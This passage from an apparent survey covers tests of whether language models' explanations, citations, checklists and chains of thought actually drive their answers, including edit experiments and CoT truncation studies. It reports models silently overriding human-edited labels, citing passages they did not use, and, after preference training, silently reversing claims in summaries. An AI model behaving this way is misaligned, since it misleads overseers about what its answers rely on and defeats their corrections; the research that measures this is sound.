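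DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and a small example shows why. Suppose that a classifier reads a film review containing the phrases "the plot is a mess" and "I walked out after an hour", along with some neutral remarks. Its confidence that the review is negative is as follows:

| Text that the classifier reads | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.97 |
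| Without "the plot is a mess" | 0.96 |
| Without "I walked out after an hour" | 0.95 |
| Without either phrase | 0.30 |

If the model's stated evidence is "the plot is a mess", the comprehensiveness of that label is only 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01. But the model does use the phrase, because once the other phrase is gone, deleting this one lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.30. The score is low because the other phrase is enough by itself, like the backup causes in the previous section. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the phrase made no difference.

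A label that named both phrases would score 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. Comprehensiveness therefore tests whether the label names *all* the evidence that could preserve the answer, though most labels aren't meant to be that complete. The one-phrase label does better on sufficiency. If the neutral remarks have no effect, "the plot is a mess" alone keeps the confidence near 0.95, for an excellent score of about 0.02.

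One can also delete the phrases in both orders and average each phrase's effect. "The plot is a mess" then gets (0.01 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.33 and the other phrase gets (0.02 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.34, which add up to the full 0.67. This divides the credit more fairly, but it takes four runs for two phrases, and the number of runs doubles with each additional phrase.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deleting words or pixels also produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs. The model's confidence may then fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is unfamiliar.

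*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this problem can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a uniform color reduced a standard image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the original fall happened because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

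Their remedy is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. A researcher uses a method to rank each image's pixels by importance, replaces the top-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and trains new networks on the altered data. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random replacement. Several popular methods did no better than random on this test. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in this order, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they started to remove the four useful features.

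ROAR requires new training runs for every data point, and the retrained network is not the one whose behavior the researcher wanted to explain. It also has trouble with redundancy, because a new classifier trained on reviews without "the plot is a mess" would learn to use the other phrase. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the inputs.

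Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, questioned the usual statement of the problem. If replacing some words makes a particular trained model less confident, the replacement clearly caused the loss of confidence, but they worry that the size of the loss may depend on accidents. For example, a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative might be tested by replacing the word with a special "mask" token. The network has never seen this token in training for the task, so its response depends on things like its random starting values. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this one would not.

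They therefore trained models to accept incomplete text. For each example in a training batch, they added a copy with the same correct answer but with half or more of its words removed at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models handled deletions much better. Unlike ROAR, this method can test a single explanation of a single prediction on the same model that made the prediction. However, it has to be applied during training. A company that rents access to someone else's language model can't train it, so it can't use either method and has to make edits that still read like ordinary text.

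### When the tests disagree

Even with well-behaved inputs, different tests can favor different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, *infidelity*. For explanations that give each feature a number, infidelity is the average squared error of those numbers as predictions of how much the model's score will fall without each feature, so lower is better.

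Their proof uses an invented model with four features. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and removing features 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations, and for comprehensiveness and sufficiency the rationale is the two features with the highest numbers:

| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
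|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it scores worst on the other two measures because feature 1 has its effect mainly in combination with features 3 and 4. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2 and lowers the model's score from 20 to 1, so features 1 and 2 are a poor rationale by themselves. The example proves that such reversals are possible, even for a model whose score never falls when a feature is added, but it doesn't show how common they are.

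Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure depends on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves, so no single measure has to be the right one. In their view, people agree that a faithful explanation describes the model's behavior accurately, but it is often unclear what an explanation means about that behavior. A highlighted phrase could mean that the prediction depends on the phrase, or that the phrase is enough to support the prediction.

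When American lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons. Their method divides the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, by averaging over every order in which the factors could be replaced, as in the film review above. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them.

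The averaging method is less reliable when factors act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging method gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The lender can't solve this by ranking factors by how much the score changes when each one changes alone. When two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one leaves the penalty in place, so that method would count neither, the same problem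 it had with the film review.

The same ambiguity affects a label such as "I am attending to the 30-day rule". A manager who plans to change the rule needs to know whether the decision would change with it, which is closer to comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is closer to what an auditor may need, if the auditor only wants to know whether the rule is enough to support the decision. A developer who reports that a label "passed a faithfulness test" should therefore say which of these was tested.

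### Testing a model's own list of important words

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied the same idea to language models' written explanations of their own decisions, rather than to attention weights or explanations from outside methods. Their *self-consistency checks* need only ordinary access to the model. The model classifies a text and explains its decision. The researchers then use the explanation to edit the text and have the model classify it again.

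*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of explanation that researchers can test in this way. The model can list the words that mattered, and removing them should then have a large effect on its prediction. It can write out the text with the important words erased. Or it can write a *counterfactual*, a version of the text with small changes meant to reverse the prediction.

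Madsen and colleagues found no kind of explanation that was reliable across models. In sentiment classification, Llama 2 was most faithful with counterfactuals, Mistral with lists of words, and Falcon 40B with erased text. The results also varied between tasks, and the researchers concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general. However, a list may fail the check even when it is accurate. In the film review example, a model that correctly named "the plot is a mess" as a reason would still give the same answer without that phrase, so the reason would look made up.

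These models are now old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at writing edits that reversed their own predictions, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Their edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. The paper concludes that scale makes models better at identifying the evidence behind their decisions.

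That is one possible reading, but a model could also pass the test without access to how it reached its decision. Turning a negative review into a positive one only requires information about what positive reviews look like. Any competent classifier, including the model itself, will then label the new version differently. Larger models are better at both writing and classifying, so their success rate would rise for this reason alone, and their edits would look more like a person's. A list of words is a harder test in this respect, because the model has to predict which deletions will affect its output and cannot add new text that changes the label.

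These checks also concern explanations that the model gives after its decision, and they test whether it can describe what that decision depends on. A label that comes before the answer could also influence the answer, but the checks do not measure that influence.

### Moving a citation with four words

A citation identifies exactly what it refers to, so it should be an easy kind of label to test. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the model used that passage. A model that already knows the answer can write it and then cite whichever passage seems to fit, which they call *post-rationalization*.

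They devised a test for this, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five retrieved passages, and required it to end every sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. With the originally cited passage still present, they ran the model again and checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

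In one case, the question was who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The summary did not otherwise mention Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

The citation moved in this way for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) on NQ, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but 2.9% (25 of 864) on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. RAGTruth also has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explained the lower rate. They caution against treating the rate from any one dataset as a property of the model.

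In the main version of the test, the four planted words caused the full 14.0%. Removing them restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picked its most probable next token, so without them it would give its original answer, which did not cite the altered passage for that sentence.

The control matters more in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages that it already cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. Editing the passage therefore made the model cite it less, but without the control, those rates would look like a large increase.

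Rewarding correct answers does not seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On NQ their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. None was detectably better than the original model on any dataset, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could have missed a change of a few points, but it would probably have detected a seven-point change. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to search.

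Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as evidence that the model cited a passage it had not used. They acknowledge that the model may instead be crudely following its instruction to answer only from the passages, by citing the one with the closest wording. After the change, the cartoon summary does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan did not check the moved citations by hand to see how often each reading fits.

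The experiment directly shows that citations sometimes follow surface wording, but not what the answer relied on. The model may have learned in training who played the Joker, in which case its answer relied on neither passage and the original citation was no more faithful than the second. For the same reason, the 86% of citations on NQ that did not move to the altered passage aren't necessarily faithful. A researcher could test what the answer relies on by changing the actor's name in the article about Ledger, and in any other passage that gives it, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

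### What deletion leaves unknown about the label

That experiment, like erasure, would test whether the answer depends on what the label refers to, but neither can show whether the label itself helped produce the answer. If a researcher deletes the passage about the smaller radius from the silicon answer and runs the grader again, the grader also fills in a new checklist, so any fall in the mark is a total effect. The erasure score is the same whether the mark fell because item 6 turned False or because the network judged the shorter answer directly.

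Deleting or replacing evidence, however carefully, measures whether the output relies on that evidence, but not whether the label mediates the effect. To measure mediation, a researcher has to change the checklist while keeping the student's answer fixed.

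## Editing a checklist, rubric or trace and seeing whether the answer follows

In the silicon example, Somov and colleagues changed the checklist and kept the student's answer the same. They ran the same kind of experiment with 12 open models on four tasks, which makes it the most direct test of whether an answer depends on its label. In each task, a fixed rule turns the label into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer:

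- **RiceChem** has 1,233 student answers in this experiment, and the grade is again the number of checklist items marked True.
- **AVeriTeC** has 178 claims to fact-check. The label is a set of yes/no answers to between one and seven supporting questions, and the answer is "Supported" or "Refuted".
- **TabFact** has 1,252 statements about tables. The label is a query in a small formal language, which might count the rows with a certain value, and the answer is the result of running it.
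- **CRUXEval** has 788 short Python functions, each with an input. The label is a *trace*, which lists the value of every variable line by line, and the answer is what the function returns.

### Two kinds of edit and three scores

The model first writes a label and an answer. If the label is correct, the researchers put an error into it (a *counterfactual* edit). If the label is wrong, they replace it with the reference label (a *correction*). Of the two silicon answers described earlier, the good one got a counterfactual edit (7 to 6) and the weaker one got a correction (6 to 2).

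The researchers insert the edited label into the model's reply as if the model had written it. The inserted text ends with a phrase such as "Final grade (0-8):", and the model adds only the answer, so it cannot comment on the label or say that it disagrees.

Three scores summarize the results:

- **F_ID** is the share of cases in which the model's original answer matches its own label under the rule. (ID stands for "in-distribution".)
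- **F_OOD** is the share in which the new answer matches the edited label.
- **F_Strong** is the share in which both match.

The *gap*, F_ID minus F_Strong, covers the cases in which the answer matched the label before someone edited it but not after. The good silicon answer counts towards all three scores. The weaker one counts only towards F_OOD, if its printed checklist, with four Trues and a grade of 6, is accurate.

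A high F_ID is weak evidence that the answer depends on the label, as is any agreement between the two. Correcting a label is a similarly weak test, because the corrected label implies the right answer, which the model might also reach from the input. Only a counterfactual edit makes the label and the input point to different answers.

### Results on the four tasks

Averaged over all 12 models and rounded, the scores were:

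| Task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report that the gap is around 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks, but this range matches their table only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is excluded. They conclude that labels act as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

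The small gap on TabFact is misleading. Few answers there matched the model's own query before the edit, probably because the smaller models struggled to write valid queries, so the edit could break few matches. Among the answers that did match, the edit broke the match for about 25% on TabFact, 28% on RiceChem, 35% on AVeriTeC and 51% on CRUXEval.

On RiceChem, larger models followed the checklist better. The gap was 36 points for Gemma-2 2B and 27 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but only 10 for Qwen-3 32B and 6 for Llama-3.1 70B. These models could not reliably match the teaching assistants' grades without a checklist, so they had no good alternative to adding up its items. (They did no better with one. Average accuracy was 0.27 without a checklist and 0.28 with it.)

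The Python task gave nearly the opposite result. One function adds 1 to its input and returns double the sum, so an input of 3 gives *y* = 4 and an output of 8. The researchers changed the trace to *y* = 7, which implies an output of 14. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but its F_Strong was only 0.16. Qwen-3 32B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.24.

Somov and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, but it appears only in the Qwen family. Llama-3.1 70B kept 0.43 of an initial 0.60, a slightly larger fraction than the smaller Llama models did, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers propose that a model that is good at code doesn't need the trace because it can compute the output from the function itself.

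In most combinations of model and task, answers followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This is discouraging for a teacher, who would edit a checklist to fix a mistake, not to introduce one. But corrections apply only to cases where the model got the label wrong, which are probably harder, so the comparison doesn't show that the same model would treat a true and a false edit to the same checklist differently.

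### Miscounting the label or bypassing it

A model that fails to write 6 after the edited silicon checklist may have miscounted the Trues or graded the student's text directly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls reasoning *stepwise* if the answer depends only on the written step, and *skip-step* if it depends only on the original input. For the Python function with the edited trace, stepwise reasoning gives 14 and skip-step reasoning gives 8. An answer of 15 would suggest an arithmetic mistake, but F_Strong counts 8 and 15 as the same failure.

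To separate the two explanations, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models an external tool that applies the rule. After the checklist, the model calls the tool with a list such as [True, False, True] instead of writing a grade, and the tool returns the total. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 0.03. The exceptions were mainly small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B.

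The researchers conclude that much of the original failure came from difficulty in applying the rule. For CRUXEval, though, they read the same improvement as proof that the models had been actively bypassing the trace. The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the tool removes both problems. It does the calculation, and it receives only the list, so nothing else can affect its result. The model only has to copy the list from just above, so the experiment measures how well models copy an argument into a tool call.

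In 37% of cases, Qwen-3 8B's grade on RiceChem didn't match its own checklist, even though the checklist was unedited. Miscounting is a plausible cause, although the model may also have judged some essays as a whole. On the Python task, miscounting is a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's results, because doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4. A useful control would be to show the model the edited checklist without the student's answer and ask for the total. If it then counted correctly, its failures with the answer present would have to come from the direct path from answer to grade.

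The size of the tool's benefit is also uncertain. In their discussion of the tool, Somov and colleagues report an original AVeriTeC gap of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but in their main table they report 0.41 and 0.17. The gaps with the tool are small whichever figures are correct.

Making the answer follow the label didn't make it more accurate. With the tool, average accuracy barely changed on RiceChem (0.28 to 0.29) and fell on the other three tasks, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval. When a model fills in a checklist badly, a tool that follows the checklist carries the mistakes into the answer. On AVeriTeC, the checklist itself seems to have hurt performance. The 11 models tested both ways averaged 0.82 without it and 0.61 with it.

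### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that the label may have been edited, so the model could treat a conflict between the label and the input as a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. One says that the label may have changed and takes priority over the original input. The other calls the label the ultimate truth, even when it contradicts common sense, and says that only compliance with it matters.

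The paper describes the gains as limited and inconsistent, which is accurate for the two 8B models it discusses. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem but rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC.

Several larger models gained much more on AVeriTeC. Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76, Qwen-3 14B from 0.46 to 0.65 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. These models could follow the edited checklist once the prompt gave it priority, so inability didn't cause at least some of their earlier failures. The AVeriTeC instructions also tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify which combinations of answers support a claim, so the model has to infer the rule from the worked examples. If only one of several answers is flipped, a model could reasonably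 interpret the instructions as allowing it to keep the old verdict.

The strongest prompt raised Qwen3-235B's F_Strong from 0.70 to 0.86 on RiceChem but left it at 0.14 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, the model's accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Bad judgement is very unlikely to produce zero accuracy on a choice between two verdicts, so the model had probably stopped writing its verdict in a form that the researchers' software could read. Such formatting failures count as unfaithful answers in these scores.

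Preference training changes the model itself. The researchers used *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred answer followed the edited label, and the rejected answer kept to what the input implied. Qwen-3 8B's scores changed as follows:

| Task | F_ID before and after | F_Strong before and after | F_Strong as a share of F_ID |
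|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63, 0.86 | 0.52, 0.73 | 83%, 85% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72, 0.93 | 0.31, 0.29 | 43%, 31% |
| TabFact | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.26 | 68%, 79% |
| CRUXEval | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.37 | 55%, 62% |

Most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem, which Somov and colleagues present as their main success, came from better agreement between the model's grades and its own unedited checklists. Among the cases where the two matched before the edit, the share that also matched afterwards hardly changed. On AVeriTeC, training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 but did not make the answers more likely to follow an edit. A developer who measured only accuracy and self-consistency would have seen a large improvement there.

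Llama-3.1 8B gained three points or less on three of the tasks. Its F_Strong on CRUXEval rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.14, so the gain may be due to chance.

### Whether a model should follow a label it can see is false

One objection is that a capable model may be right to override a false label. In the edited Python trace, *x* is 3 and *y* is 7, although the function sets *y* to *x* + 1. The prompt is a request for the function's return value, with no instruction to prefer the trace if it conflicts with the code. The correct return value is 8, and a programmer who noticed the mistake would give that answer, so it seems odd to count it as a failure.

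The objection is weaker for the chemistry grader, whose instructions define the grade as the number of items marked True. A grader that writes 7 under a checklist with six items marked True has broken that rule, even if the student deserves a 7.

Deliberate overriding cannot explain the results as a whole either. If models departed from labels because they detected that the labels were false, they should follow corrections, which are true, more often than counterfactual edits, which are false. In most cases they followed the counterfactual edits more often. This explanation fits best where the model is strong at the task and the edit is plainly wrong, as with the large Qwen models on code.

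According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), an intervention can be valid even if it deliberately makes the edited claim false, provided that it changes nothing else. By that standard, the edit to *y* fairly tests whether the trace controls the answer, and for Qwen3-235B the trace mostly didn't control it.

Somov and colleagues call a model faithful if its answer changes when the label changes, which differs from how Jacovi and Goldberg use the word. As in the Paris example, a model that computes 8 through *y* = 4, and states this, could have an accurate trace and still reject a false one that replaces it. A low F_Strong therefore shows that people can't steer the model by editing the label, but it doesn't show that the original label misdescribed the computation.

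Whether the model overrides the label openly or silently also matters. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in models' reasoning on math word problems and let the models continue. They called a recovery faithful if the output identified the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning one. All three models they compared recovered more often when the planted number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error led to more open recoveries and fewer silent ones. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, the extra recoveries were mostly or entirely silent.

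Newer models trained to reason at length often write out doubts about their own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine such models, on problems that all nine had already solved. The models nearly always recovered, often after a remark beginning with "Wait". The researchers count this as robustness, although a model that similarly didn't follow the inserted text would have a lower F_Strong. Somov and colleagues' format has room only for a grade, so it can't show whether a model overrides the text openly or silently.

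A correct final answer doesn't show that the model noticed an error. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. Some models corrected themselves in a later step, but others had used background knowledge that happened to agree with the document.

Silent overriding does more harm when the model's job is to report what someone else wrote. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model should agree with and the other a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the conflicting claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The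 difference grew with model size in Llama-3.1, from 7.2 points for the 8B version to 26.1 for the 70B.

Preference training made some of this overriding harder to see. On safety-related topics, an early version of the open model Tulu-3 70B summarized 90.9% of the conflicting documents faithfully and silently reversed the claim in 6.2%. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it summarized 36.3% faithfully and silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs penalized faithful summaries of objectionable claims. Somov and colleagues used DPO to reward following the label, so its effect on overriding depends on which answers the trainers prefer.

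For oversight, the most important cases are those where the person and the model disagree. If a grader accepts a teacher's correction only when it already agrees, the teacher has no control over the grade. But a grader that follows every edit will also follow mistaken ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports both good and bad effects of following human input in medicine. One solution is to have the tool compute the grade from the teacher's checklist and the model add a note, such as "Item 7 looks True to me." The teacher's decision then stands, and the note alerts the teacher to a possible mistake.

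### Related tests on graders, diagnoses and plans

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the rubric the same and changed the text under evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged two responses to the same conversation, one written to satisfy a criterion and one to fail it. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs, though ambiguous criteria or badly constructed responses may account for some of the failures. Even if a grade reliably follows a checklist, the checklist is a poor basis for the grade if it doesn't respond to changes in the student's answer.

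In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested only corrections. They trained a model to state a few findings about an image of a skin lesion, such as an atypical pigment network, and then decide whether the lesion was melanoma. In 73 of 395 test cases, both the diagnosis and at least one stated finding were wrong. The researchers replaced the wrong findings in those cases with the correct ones, about two per case, and had the model diagnose again. Accuracy across all 395 cases rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, so about 20 of the 73 diagnoses became correct.

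The comparison system suggests that the model may not have ignored the other 53 corrections. That system was a *concept bottleneck model*, which computes its diagnosis only from its scores for a fixed list of findings, so it can't bypass them. Correcting its findings in 82 cases fixed about 16 diagnoses, a smaller share than for the first model. A correction can fail because the model has learned a poor rule for diagnosing from the findings, or because the findings don't determine the diagnosis. Somov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which the label determines the answer.

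With software agents, the edited text can be a plan for the whole task. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. The standard plan helped the agent fix more bugs than no plan, reminders during the run helped it keep to the plan, and a poor plan was worse than none. The plan therefore influenced the results, but people supplied it, so this doesn't show how much an agent depends on a plan it writes itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method for testing that, which replaces one of the agent's own reasoning steps with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue to a new answer. Unlike the chemistry grader, the agent can then notice the contradiction and work around it in later steps.

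The results in *Breaking the Chain* come from open models that are modest by late-2026 standards, because most commercial models don't let researchers insert text into the model's reply. The researchers also switched off the Qwen 3 models' built-in reasoning mode to keep the comparison with other models fair. With that mode on, a model could recount the Trues before grading, which might make it follow edits more often, or it could compare the checklist with the student's answer and reject the edit.

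## Cutting short, corrupting and swapping written reasoning

Unlike a completed checklist, free-form reasoning has no fixed rule that turns it into an answer. Most experiments on chains of thought therefore check only whether the answer changes when researchers shorten, corrupt or replace the text.

### The tests of 2023

Many later experiments adapt those of Lanham and colleagues, whose main model was an unreleased Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For each question, it wrote about four sentences of reasoning and then chose an answer from a list.

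The researchers interfered with the model's written reasoning in two ways. In the first, they cut it off before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left. In the second, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model write the rest from that point. One algebra question said that 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

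The table gives the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text:

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
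| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Answers to the algebra problems depended heavily on the reasoning, while answers to the easy science questions hardly did. The accuracy gained from reasoning does not explain how strongly answers depended on it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point but changed many answers, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

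Some of the spread follows from the model's accuracy. On ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions, however the model used its reasoning. On AQuA they could differ on far more. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its reasoning there because it could not solve the problems without it.

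Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning, a measure that needs less computation. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often as the models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

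### Whether the measure tracks accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes on three families of open models, but not the tests with cut or corrupted reasoning. In the Llama 2 family, larger models again kept the same answer more often. In the Pythia family, the smallest and largest models kept their answers most often, much as in Anthropic's family, but the turning point came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

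The smallest models often kept their answers for a different reason. Many favored a particular letter, and a model that picks (A) regardless of the question will pick it with or without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options, measuring how often the model chose the same letter without reasoning, and dividing the original score by that rate. The small Pythia models then no longer stood out, but the corrected score closely followed accuracy. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 74% of the score's variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction.

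Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the measure, since a model's reasoning should not count as less faithful merely because the model is more often right. However, the correction itself produces some of the correlation. For example, a model that always picks (A) and a model that always picks the right one of four options both have an original score of 1, because each gives the same answer with or without reasoning. After the options are shuffled, the first model still chooses the same letter every time, so its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. The second chooses the same letter only when the right option happens to keep it, which is a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 1/0.25 = 4.

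The original measure still has the problem seen on ARC Easy, where an accurate model has few answers to change. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may hold the information from the written steps in their weights. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

### Reasoning written for another problem

Cut or corrupted reasoning is visibly damaged, which may affect the answer in its own right. Swapping avoids this. When Paul and colleagues gave the question about Poseidon and Vulcan the reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune, the text was fluent and correct for the question it came from. They measured both effects as falls in accuracy, the indirect one from swapping the reasoning and the direct one from swapping the question. In percentage points, the results for two OpenAI models were:

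| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT's answers to the math problems depended almost entirely on the reasoning it was given, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. In the transcripts, GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as mistaken and then wrote correct ones, which may explain the difference. Its low indirect effect therefore doesn't mean that it ignored written reasoning, because it may have followed the steps it wrote itself.

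Paul and colleagues tested smaller models with reasoning written by GPT-4. On the math problems, the indirect effect was 27.5 points for the base version of Llama 2 7B but 1.4 for the chat version, whose direct effect was 36.7. They suspect that training on human feedback discourages models from following their reasoning. But ChatGPT had the same kind of training, and its indirect effect on these problems was 57.8 with GPT-4's reasoning, so the explanation cannot hold in general. ChatGPT's indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, it was 15.3 with ChatGPT's own reasoning and only 2.6 with GPT-4's.

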